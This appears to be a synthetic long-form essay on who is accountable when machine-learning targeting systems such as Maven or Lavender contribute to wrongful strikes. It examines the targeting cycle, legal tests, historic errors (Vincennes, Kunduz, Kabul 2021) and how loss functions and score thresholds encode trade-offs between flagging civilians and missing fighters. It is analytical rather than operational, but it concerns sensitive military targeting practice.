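# Human judgment, machine-learning optimisation and accountability for errors in lethal targeting

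## Background: how targets are chosen, where machine learning enters, and what accountability means

Lethal targeting is how armed forces decide which people and objects to attack, with what weapon, and when. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders used to do nearly all of this work by hand. Over the past decade, several armed forces have given parts of it to machine-learning software, which searches satellite images for missile launchers, matches phones to names, ranks candidates and processes paperwork. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) groups Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender with it.

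Machine learning appeals to militaries because it makes targeting faster and less labour-intensive. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of more than two thousand. That comparison covers output and headcount, not how often either cell picked the wrong target. By March 2026 every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American military operations) was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

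Some of those targets will be wrong. A targeting error is an attack on a person or object that was not what the attacker believed it to be. Armies made many such errors before they used software, and the dispute is over whether software changes who can be held accountable for them.

### What a trained model is

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To build one that finds missile launchers, engineers collect examples, say a hundred thousand small satellite images, and people label each one "launcher" or "not launcher". A training program runs each image through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters to slightly reduce the mismatch, as measured by a formula called the loss function. After enough adjustments, the engineers fix the parameters and give the model unlabelled images. The model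 gives each image a score, for instance 0.83. Somebody then has to choose a threshold, and the system flags every image that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more real launchers but also produces more false positives, such as milk tankers flagged as launchers. The same procedure applies when the examples are people and the label is "militant".

### The targeting cycle, step by step

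The fullest public account of the American process is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which describes a cycle of six phases. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 that opens the way to more AI in designating targets. According to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a secondary source, the Pentagon has not released the revised text, and commanders would supervise machine recommendations and hold a veto instead of approving each engagement in advance. Outsiders cannot check that reading, so this section uses the 2018 edition.

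The targeting cycle starts when a commander issues guidance on what the operation should achieve, which targets come first, how to identify them and who may approve them. Software does less at this stage than at any other. It can alert a senior commander to unusual enemy behaviour and suggest responses, but a person sets the objective.

In the next step, target development, analysts treat the adversary as a collection of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and break each one down until they reach single entities worth attacking. Every candidate gets an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal information. Most of the machine learning is used at this step. The 18th Airborne Corps runs image models that detect launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes the detections appearing in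 real time on a map layer shared by the whole staff. Maven also cross-references military databases with open sources, possibly including social media, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

The evidence is different when the targets are people. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional case built from technologies that Airwars says advanced militaries already use. A phone enters a watched area and sends a message, which software intercepts and translates as including the words "launching soon". The system links the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man, and rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which is the threshold. The rating draws on his social-media contacts, six phone calls and three trips near a base. An analyst who does not speak the dialect has three minutes to confirm or reject it.

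Vetting means asking the intelligence agencies whether a candidate target is accurately described in its folder. It is optional, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. Commanders request it for targets that they think carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both civilian and military uses. A doubtful reply does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that such replies clarify the uncertainty and are "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Validation is a further check, in which a board or similar body compares the candidate with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of places such as schools, hospitals and religious sites.

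Software affects these checks mainly by increasing the number of targets waiting for them. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing gave a similar warning. Defense One attributes the 2026 strike on a girls' school at Minab, Iran, to a failure in validating targets at speed.

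Before approval, specialists match a weapon to the target, using a pairing that Maven can propose, and certified staff estimate the collateral damage. A lawyer advises, the commander approves a prioritised list, and Maven transmits the request up the chain of command and the answer back down. Probasco found that Army leaders hope eventually to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people shared those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". CNN, which reported the remark, noted that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where AI may be used in the process.

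The next stage is the strike, for which software can draft orders in the right format and send them to the units that will fire. Some targets turn up too late for the full cycle, usually within the current 24 hours, so staff run a compressed version of the same steps. The standards are supposed to stay the same, though according to the doctrine the target may be described in less detail before the attack.

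Last, analysts assess the damage, and Maven helps them produce and store the results. The doctrine focuses this phase on whether the strike did what the commander wanted. That is a poor way to catch a mistaken identity, because a destroyed truck looks the same whoever was driving it.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a person who decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's own definitions from Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. Under these definitions, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon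 engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts radar emitters, was arguably an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s, and Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia fielded one, the V2U, in February 2025. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites both, as well as Anduril's Altius drone. The Altius can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each attack. The same drone could therefore count as an autonomous weapon or not, depending on how its owner chooses to run it.

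Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human "in the loop" for every attack, though many people believe it does. The policy directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have deliberately left that phrase vague because they think the right level varies with the setting.

The difference matters for blame because the last human choice comes at a different point. With decision support, somebody approves the particular target, whereas the last choice with an autonomous weapon may be to switch it on hours before the strike, with no particular target in mind.

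Regulation follows the same line. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires weapon designers to use technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Because the directive is about weapons, it is unclear how far it applies to software that advises people earlier in the process. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software chain as a weapon system in its own right. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

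### Three legal tests

The law of war applies the same tests to an attack whether a person or a program proposed the target. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan sets out these tests for a military that uses AI.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The rule is hard to apply when a target's status is in doubt. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has staff presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation denying that customary law contains such a presumption for persons or objects. It moved closer to its allies in 2023, when the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual to have commanders presume that a target is protected unless the available information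 indicates that it is a military objective.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Both are forecasts with no common unit of measurement, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

Precautions are the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, before and during the attack. Software most affects what counts as "feasible". A tool that finds targets in seconds might free hours for checking them, or it might just produce more targets.

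These tests depend on what the attacker knew, expected and could feasibly have checked, so an attack that kills civilians by mistake does not automatically fail any of them.

### Four senses of accountability

Suppose Christo is a volunteer delivering food, and the strike kills him. People who ask who is accountable for his death may mean any of four things.

Accountability may mean moral blame, which depends on what each person knew, could have found out and could have done. An analyst given three minutes and an unreadable message may be less to blame than whoever decided that three minutes was enough.

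Accountability may mean individual criminal liability. For a court to convict a named person, prosecutors would have to prove that the person committed a forbidden act with the required state of mind, or mens rea. Someone can deserve a good deal of blame without having committed a crime.

Under the international law of state responsibility, the conduct of a country's armed forces counts as the country's own, so a state that breaks the rules owes reparation even if nobody identifies the officer at fault. There must still be a breach, and an honest mistake may not be one.

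Finally, accountability includes the institution's duty to find out what happened, tell those entitled to know, and change whatever caused it. This duty applies even if nobody is guilty, but fulfilling it requires records and a willingness to disclose them. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks on the "double black box", in which government secrecy surrounds a system that is already opaque. Khachatryan proposes that armed forces record the names of responsible people in each system's logs, so that investigators could trace a fault years later.

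A death like Christo's could leave a responsibility gap, in which blame seems appropriate but no one meets the conditions for it. Even then, the state would owe his family compensation and the army would owe them an explanation.

### The argument

The case against machine-assisted targeting often runs these matters together. Laid out in order, it goes like this:

1. A targeting model optimises a measured quantity. It does not understand the situation that it scores.
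2. Nobody has adequately validated the data on which it was trained.
3. Its computations are opaque: they are too large for anyone to read, so nobody can tell why it gave the output it did.
4. Therefore, when such a model picks the wrong target, nobody can properly assign responsibility for the error.

Versions of this argument also appear outside philosophy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand as saying, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," which is close to the first premise. Khachatryan shares much of the worry behind the second and third premises, warning of outdated training data and of outputs that even a system's creators cannot fully explain, but draws a nearly opposite conclusion. Khachatryan argues that because software cannot form intent or stand trial, responsibility has to stay with the people who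 build, approve and use it.

So the fourth line does not follow from the first three alone. The argument needs another premise, perhaps that nobody can fairly answer for an error unless someone can explain how it arose inside the tool. It also needs to specify which of the four kinds of accountability is supposed to fail. If human analysts also rely on crude indicators, learn from experience that nobody audited and cannot fully explain their own judgments, the same reasoning would undermine responsibility for ordinary human targeting. Each premise and the inference therefore need separate tests, starting with how people choose targets without a model and how often they get it wrong.

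## How people make targeting decisions, and what follows when they are wrong

### Identifying a target

Analysts rarely have proof that somebody is an enemy fighter. They have a car seen from above, part of a phone call or an informant's word, and they check whether these agree. An informant may have a grudge and a phone may have changed hands, so analysts put more trust in a claim that unconnected sources support. But sources can look unconnected when they are not. If a drone crew watches a house because of a tip, and then finds a visitor suspicious because of the house, the crew's suspicion still rests on the tip and does not corroborate it.

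With enough time, the crew can learn a "pattern of life": who sleeps in the house, when the children leave, which cars come and go. This helps planners estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. Sometimes it is also the only evidence against the target. In a "signature strike", the attackers do not know the names of the men they kill and select them by behaviour they associate with militants. Heller (2023), a professor of international law, writes in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the vast majority of drone killings have been signature strikes. So people were already choosing targets by a proxy, a measurable feature used in place of what they wanted to know, without a trained model.

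Before they fire, American forces need "positive identification", which usually means reasonable certainty that the object of the attack is a lawful military target. Despite its name, positive identification does not require anyone to know who the target is. The rules do not define reasonable certainty as a percentage, and two careful crews could watch the same footage and disagree about whether it had been met.

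Commanders also have legal advisers. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to provide them, and the United States does so although it has not ratified the treaty. A good adviser asks what the evidence is and who has checked it, but works from the same folder as everyone else, so legal review can easily miss a false fact in it.

The legal test is then whether a reasonable commander, making reasonable use of the information available at the time, would have ordered the attack. This standard comes partly from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. A Nuremberg tribunal acquitted him of that charge because of how the situation had looked to him when he gave the order. The standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, and it means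 that a decision can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

### What reading intention and custom adds

A soldier who climbs out of a trench with his hands up is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack him. *Targeting people* (2019), a summary of the rules by the campaign group Article 36, lists people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender alongside the unconscious, the shipwrecked and the wounded. The Red Cross's commentary on the treaty lists the usual signals, such as laying down arms and raising the hands, or waving a white flag. Heller concludes that recognising surrender mostly means recognising objects and postures. A soldier who wants to surrender but shows no sign of it is still a lawful target.

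By contrast, Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that an attacker who recognises surrender is recognising an intention, because the signals of surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit.

Heller seems right about the textbook case, but a surrendering man's arm might be broken, so that he raises only one hand. His rifle might be hanging from its sling because he cannot lift it off, and he might be shouting in a language that nobody opposite speaks. A person can work out that he is trying to surrender by imagining being in his position, even though he has given none of the standard signals properly. However, people do not do this reliably. Heller points out that fighters have faked surrender and civilian status for centuries, and they would have stopped if it did not work on human soldiers.

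Custom matters more in a second case. A drone crew sees a man with a rifle sitting on a ridge above a road at dawn, and he looks like a lookout. Someone who knows the valley would know that herders there carry rifles against wolves and thieves, would look for goats further down the slope, and would see that the ridge is the obvious place to watch them from. Carrying a rifle does not in itself count as taking part in hostilities, which legally requires a specific hostile act. If nearly every man in the valley owns a rifle, carrying one is very weak evidence that a man is a fighter.

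The crew has this knowledge only if someone has lived in the valley or asked, though; being human is not enough. Heller borrows a scenario from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which a commander has credible intelligence that three enemy officials are in a white Jeep with a black roof. Most cars in the area fit that description, but the commander never asks how many do before destroying such a Jeep and killing civilians.

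### How this judgment fails

Heller collects dozens of studies of how people's decisions go wrong in conditions like those of combat, many of them about the effects of expectation. In one, American military cadets saw a face and then a man holding either a gun or a tool, and had to decide at once whether to shoot. They mistook more tools for guns after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. In another, operators of the Patriot air-defence system judged whether aircraft were hostile. Misleading evidence affected their judgments more when it came early, because they had made up their minds before better evidence arrived. Confirmation bias makes this worse, since people look for evidence that fits what they already believe and give it more weight.

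Tired people check less. In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Fear has a similar effect. Police officers in a state of high anxiety made almost twice as many wrong decisions as calm ones and shot roughly one in five of the suspects who were surrendering. Training does not seem to reduce these effects much. The US and Canadian militaries have both studied ways of reducing bias and reached pessimistic conclusions.

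These studies are mostly simulations, and some of the subjects were police officers. They show which way people tend to err, but not how often soldiers err in war. Much of the evidence is also about people holding guns. An analyst approving targets from an office has little reason to fear for her life, so expectation and fatigue are probably bigger problems for her.

In the most relevant experiment, published in 1993, trained naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They neglected the base rate (how common hostile aircraft were), let the order of the evidence sway them, and best remembered the evidence that supported their conclusion. Experienced officers did no better than trainees. A real crew had made much the same mistakes in 1988.

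### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft. About seven minutes after the ship first detected the plane, Captain Will Rogers decided to shoot it down, and all 290 people on board died.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes. The first error was misidentifying the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a ship's radio query with a code, and Flight 655 was sending a civilian one. An operator also picked up a military code, probably from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. His equipment did not follow the airliner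 automatically, so he would have had to adjust it by hand. He reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the air-defence coordinator had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the plane was late. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody pursued the idea.

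The second error is harder to understand. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the airliner was flying slowly and climbing inside a civilian air corridor, and the ship's radar showed this correctly. Yet a crew member began calling out that the plane was descending towards them and speeding up, and by the end he was yelling. His own screen would have shown it climbing. The senior air-defence officer did not check the same figures on the console directly in front of him before passing the warning to Rogers, who was concentrating on the gunboats. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer said of his men. According to Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly.

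Nothing on the screen could account for the false reports, so the lead investigator called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once the crew member was sure an F-14 was attacking, his mind rejected whatever did not fit. The term names the error but does not really explain it. No one could trace how he had gone from correct data to a false report, so opacity was a problem in targeting long before machine learning.

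Despite the opacity, investigators established who had said what, and when, and who had failed to check. Their superiors disagreed about how much the last false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the plane was still coming straight at the ship from a military airfield and not answering warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the threat.

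Crist issued the air-defence officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to verify what he told his captain. Crowe did not consider the officer culpable and recommended withdrawing the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed. Carlucci also approved the finding that Rogers had acted reasonably, so nobody on the ship was punished. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

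### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given the US military its coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

The crew was looking for a different building, an Afghan intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized. According to the US military's investigation, the gunship had left in a hurry without a normal briefing and without the no-strike list on board. An electronic failure then cut off its email and video links. The crew thought somebody had fired a missile at them and moved several miles away, which made their targeting system less accurate. When they entered the correct coordinates, the system pointed to an empty field. They therefore looked for the nearest large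 building that matched a verbal description, and found the hospital.

Up to this point, the errors came mostly from bad luck and bad equipment. But when the gunship returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the right building, and the crew stayed with the one they had already chosen, where they had seen no hostile activity. Heller, following the law professor Peter Margulies, adds that the Americans took a distinctive arch as confirmation, although arches are common in the region. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had access to the no-strike list but did not match the coordinates to it. MSF telephoned roughly ten minutes into the attack, but the firing had ended by the time officers understood what was happening.

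Central Command announced in April 2016 that it had taken action against 16 people, including a general. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but Central Command said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. MSF asked for an independent inquiry and did not get one.

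### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, American forces expecting another attack followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours and destroyed it with a drone-launched missile as it pulled into a courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after reporters had shown who Ahmadi was.

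The intelligence had mentioned a car of that make and model. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and attributed it largely to confirmation bias. According to Heller, the Americans discounted evidence that did not fit, including that a California-based nutrition charity was at a place they were watching and that people were moving unexpectedly in the compound. Said also found that the video showed a child in the courtyard about two minutes before the strike, though the child was easy to miss. He concluded that nobody had broken the law, and in December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish no one.

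The Kabul strike suggests that more time does not always prevent mistakes. The crew of the *Vincennes* had minutes to decide, in the middle of a gun battle. The people following Ahmadi had most of a day and were in no danger from the car, though they believed that others were. Each stop he made gave them something else to interpret as preparation for a bombing.

### What the casualty files show

Three notorious cases could be unrepresentative. In December 2021 the *New York Times* published reporter Azmat Khan's study of more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, most of them from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. None of the files the paper obtained recorded a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action.

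That suggests the military was unusually strict over Kunduz, where it took some kind of action against 16 people. It does not prove that nobody did anything wrong, because the military was assessing its own strikes, often without visiting the site or interviewing survivors. Nor does it prove that everybody escaped punishment, since the Pentagon may have dealt with some cases elsewhere. Deaths for which no one was held accountable were already the normal result, which is relevant to fears that software will produce them.

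The files are less useful for estimating how often people misidentify targets. The military attributed only about 4% of the cases it accepted to misidentification. At the sites that Khan and her colleagues visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Heller cites an estimate by the analyst Larry Lewis that it caused half of all civilian casualties in Afghanistan. These figures cover different wars and count different things. None is an error rate, because that would require knowing how many strikes hit the people they were meant to hit.

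### Heller's idealised human and Bo's reply

Heller argues that the case against autonomous weapons repeatedly compares the machine with a soldier who does not exist. Critics point out that machines lack common sense, compassion and a grasp of other people's intentions, but they assume a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of the decision and acts on what he has decided. Heller uses the psychological evidence to challenge that assumption, and his examples include the *Vincennes*, Kunduz and Kabul.

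Heller takes an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch expects a human soldier to recognise a game where a machine might identify a threat. Heller agrees that a person is better equipped to recognise the game, at least if the guns look real. He then changes the soldier to a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just watched a friend die, and the children to fifteen-year-old boys. The recruit still has the capacity to understand what is going on, but he may well shoot.

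In Heller's view, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation if the weapon would comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would. He applies the same comparison to accountability, so errors for which no one is criminally responsible count against autonomous weapons only if the weapons make more of them than people do.

Heller is right that anyone who says understanding makes human targeting safer has to count the times when people had the capacity to understand and did not use it. His case for the machines is much weaker. Two of his main figures are for a Chinese company's program that sorted photographs of consumer goods with about 95% accuracy, and a security product that recognises certain weapon types with nearly 95% certainty. Neither figure is good evidence of how a system would perform on a battlefield full of dust, camouflage and people trying to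 deceive it. His later reply to critics, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025), calls the superiority of machines a prediction that could prove wrong. It puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, and accepts that in dense urban fighting the machines may not match soldiers for decades, if ever.

Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, thinks that Heller is comparing two things, people and machines, that armed forces increasingly combine. Her paper, *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), makes this objection without defending the idealised soldier. People choose the data, label it and decide what counts as suspicious. The model then ranks the targets, and its ranking influences the person who approves them. Bo cites a report that Israeli personnel spent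 about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed, mostly to check that the target was a man. If he was the wrong man, it is hard to say whether the person or the software made the mistake. Bo also refers to what the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik calls "forced errors", where a person makes the fatal mistake but earlier faults in the system had made it inevitable.

She also asks how anyone could compare the error rates when militaries keep so much secret and good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller replies that psychologists have measured human error in many realistic experiments. That is true but does not answer her question, because an experiment on frightened police officers cannot measure how often a targeting cell picks the wrong house. The published shares of misidentification, which range from 4% to a half, do not measure this either.

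Bo's claim that human and machine errors are hard to separate is weaker, at least as a general rule. The *Vincennes* investigators could separate them, finding that the radar had the altitude right and the crew had it wrong, because the ship had recorded both the data and the operators' actions. The case also gives Bo some support, because the operator's equipment made it easy to attach the wrong code to a plane, and the large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time, a limitation Crowe wanted the Navy to look into. Whether investigators can separate the two kinds of error seems to depend a good deal on what the system records.

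A military could also get around part of her objection by comparing cells that use the software with cells that do not, and counting the wrong targets in each, without deciding whether a person or a program caused each mistake. Heller comes close to this when he says that whether decision-support software helps or hampers soldiers is an empirical question. He accepts that automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine against other evidence, is real, but adds that people can also distrust a machine that is right. Such a trial would show whether the software saves lives, but not who is to blame for the deaths that still occur.

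Heller and Bo draw different conclusions from the lack of criminal responsibility for honest human mistakes. Heller uses it as the baseline for judging machines, while Bo regards it as a failure that the law should correct. She quotes Khan and the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The specialist who estimated the casualties felt pressure from the commander, the commander trusted the estimate, and both can point to poor intelligence. Bo fears that AI will spread the blame across even more people and steps.

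Bo's argument is stronger here. In the Kunduz, Kabul and *Vincennes* cases, investigators could identify evidence that someone had available and missed or ignored. The consequences depended on how the military and the law treat honest mistakes, and Kunduz was the only case in which anyone lost a command.

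## What a targeting model is trained to optimise

The first premise of the argument against machine-assisted targeting, that a model optimises a measured quantity, is true. Engineers can write that quantity down exactly, though nobody could do the same for whatever guided the crew member who called out false altitudes on the *Vincennes*. The remaining questions are how much the quantity differs from what a commander wants to know, and who chose it.

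### The training rule

*The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard rule for models that learn from labelled examples: choose the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. In symbols, training tries to minimise

E(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)), adding up over i = 1 to N.

N is the number of training examples. Each xᵢ is one example, such as a satellite image or a month of somebody's phone records, and yᵢ is its label, which is 1 for "launcher" or "militant" and 0 for anything else. θ stands for all the model's parameters, and f(xᵢ; θ) is the score the model gives xᵢ with those parameters. The loss function ℓ turns the mismatch between score and label into a number. Σ means adding these numbers up, and dividing by N makes E(θ) their average.

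For yes-or-no labels, engineers usually pick a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the label is 1, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score. This is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9, 0.7 for a score of 0.5, and 2.3 for a score of 0.1. If the label is 0, the same formula applies to one minus the score.

A training program lowers the average in small steps, each of which follows the rule

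new θ = old θ − τ ∇E(old θ).

The gradient ∇E lists, for each parameter, how steeply the average loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The step size τ is a small number that the engineers choose.

A toy model with a single parameter shows what one training step does. The model scores people by how often they pass an enemy base each month. Its parameter is 0.5, and the next example is a man labelled "civilian" who passed twice. The model multiplies 0.5 by 2 and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, which comes out at 0.73, too high for a civilian. The program calculates that the loss would rise if the parameter went up, so it lowers the parameter to about 0.35, using a step size of 0.1. The same man would now score 0.67. If the next example is a militant who passed the base nine times, the program will raise the parameter a little. Over many examples, the parameter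 settles around the value that gives the lowest average loss.

Real models have millions or billions of parameters, and each step adjusts all of them. The training set may be just as large, and *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that computing the exact gradient over so many examples is often impossible. Engineers therefore estimate the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

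The formula has no terms for surrender, proportionality or the reasons herders carry rifles. These can affect the result only if someone has recorded them, directly or indirectly, in the examples or labels. Whether a function fitted this way can still come to understand a situation is a separate question. The formula also averages the error across examples, so the average can be very low even when the model is badly wrong about some rare kind of person.

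### From a score to a flag

An army can change what a model flags without retraining it, just by moving the threshold. Suppose that a model examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. These invented figures show what might happen at three settings:

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
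| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 150 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 800 | 11% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the analysts have to rule out 800 other vehicles, while at 0.9, 40 launchers remain free to fire. A better model would improve the results at every threshold, but someone would still have to choose which threshold to use.

How should they pick? Suppose that the score is an honest probability, p, that a person is a fighter. Flagging him is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving him alone is a mistake with probability p. Write F for the cost of flagging a civilian and M for the cost of missing a fighter. Flagging has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

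p > F / (F + M).

Anyone who thinks that flagging a civilian is nine times as bad as missing a fighter should therefore set the threshold at 0.9. The same formula can be used to work out the ratio that a threshold implies. In Airwars' fictional case, the threshold for Christo was seven out of ten. If seven meant a 70% probability, that threshold would make sense only for someone who thought that wrongly flagging a civilian was about 2.3 times as bad as missing a soldier. An army that used it would be accepting roughly that ratio, even if it did not want to put the ratio in a manual.

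Setting a threshold is harder when a model's scores are not accurate probabilities, as is the case for many models. Only half of the people who score 0.8 might really be fighters. The harm from a false positive also depends on what happens next. If the flag leads to a week of further checking, it wastes some analysts' time, but if it leads to a three-minute review and a missile, it may kill someone. A threshold that was reasonable for surveillance could therefore be reckless for strikes.

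Engineers can also weight the errors earlier, in the loss function, by multiplying the loss on every "civilian" example by, say, ten. Counting every example equally, which is the default, is also a choice, and it can be a bad one when targets are rare. If one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, a model that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

So people always set the relative weight of the two errors, even if they never discussed it. In *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error*, Aradau and Blanke call such trade-offs everyday political decisions. They cite an expert witness in a British court case over police facial recognition, who noted that most such systems let the user change the settings. So the customer, the manufacturer or both may be responsible for the setting.

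The choice of threshold can leave a record, as it did in British policing. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes a system that searches for faces resembling a suspect's, and that gave worse results for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its order the next month.

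An investigator could find out who raised that threshold, who lowered it again and what they knew about the consequences. Investigators can usually learn less about what an American crew took "reasonable certainty" to mean. However, the police council and the Home Office refused to tell Liberty Investigates the current threshold, and an army would probably be at least as secretive.

### What different models optimise

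Software for targeting usually combines several models, and engineers train them towards different goals.

To train an image detector, people draw labelled boxes around the launchers in a set of pictures. The loss typically has two parts, one for giving an object the wrong name and one for putting the box in the wrong place. These labels are relatively good, because a specialist can often tell a launcher from a tanker by looking. But the model is fitted to appearances, so a convincing inflatable decoy will get a high score, as will a real launcher that its crew abandoned last week.

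Some image systems look for anomalies instead. One common design, the autoencoder, compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. Its training uses no labels and minimises the difference between the original and the copy. A model trained on ordinary scenes reconstructs them well and unusual ones badly, so engineers treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. In Airwars' story, algorithms of this general sort mark twelve sites of unusual activity, including a disused community centre with lorries coming and going, and the military designates them as potential targets. An anomaly score measures how unusual a place looks, so a newly opened food distribution centre could score very high.

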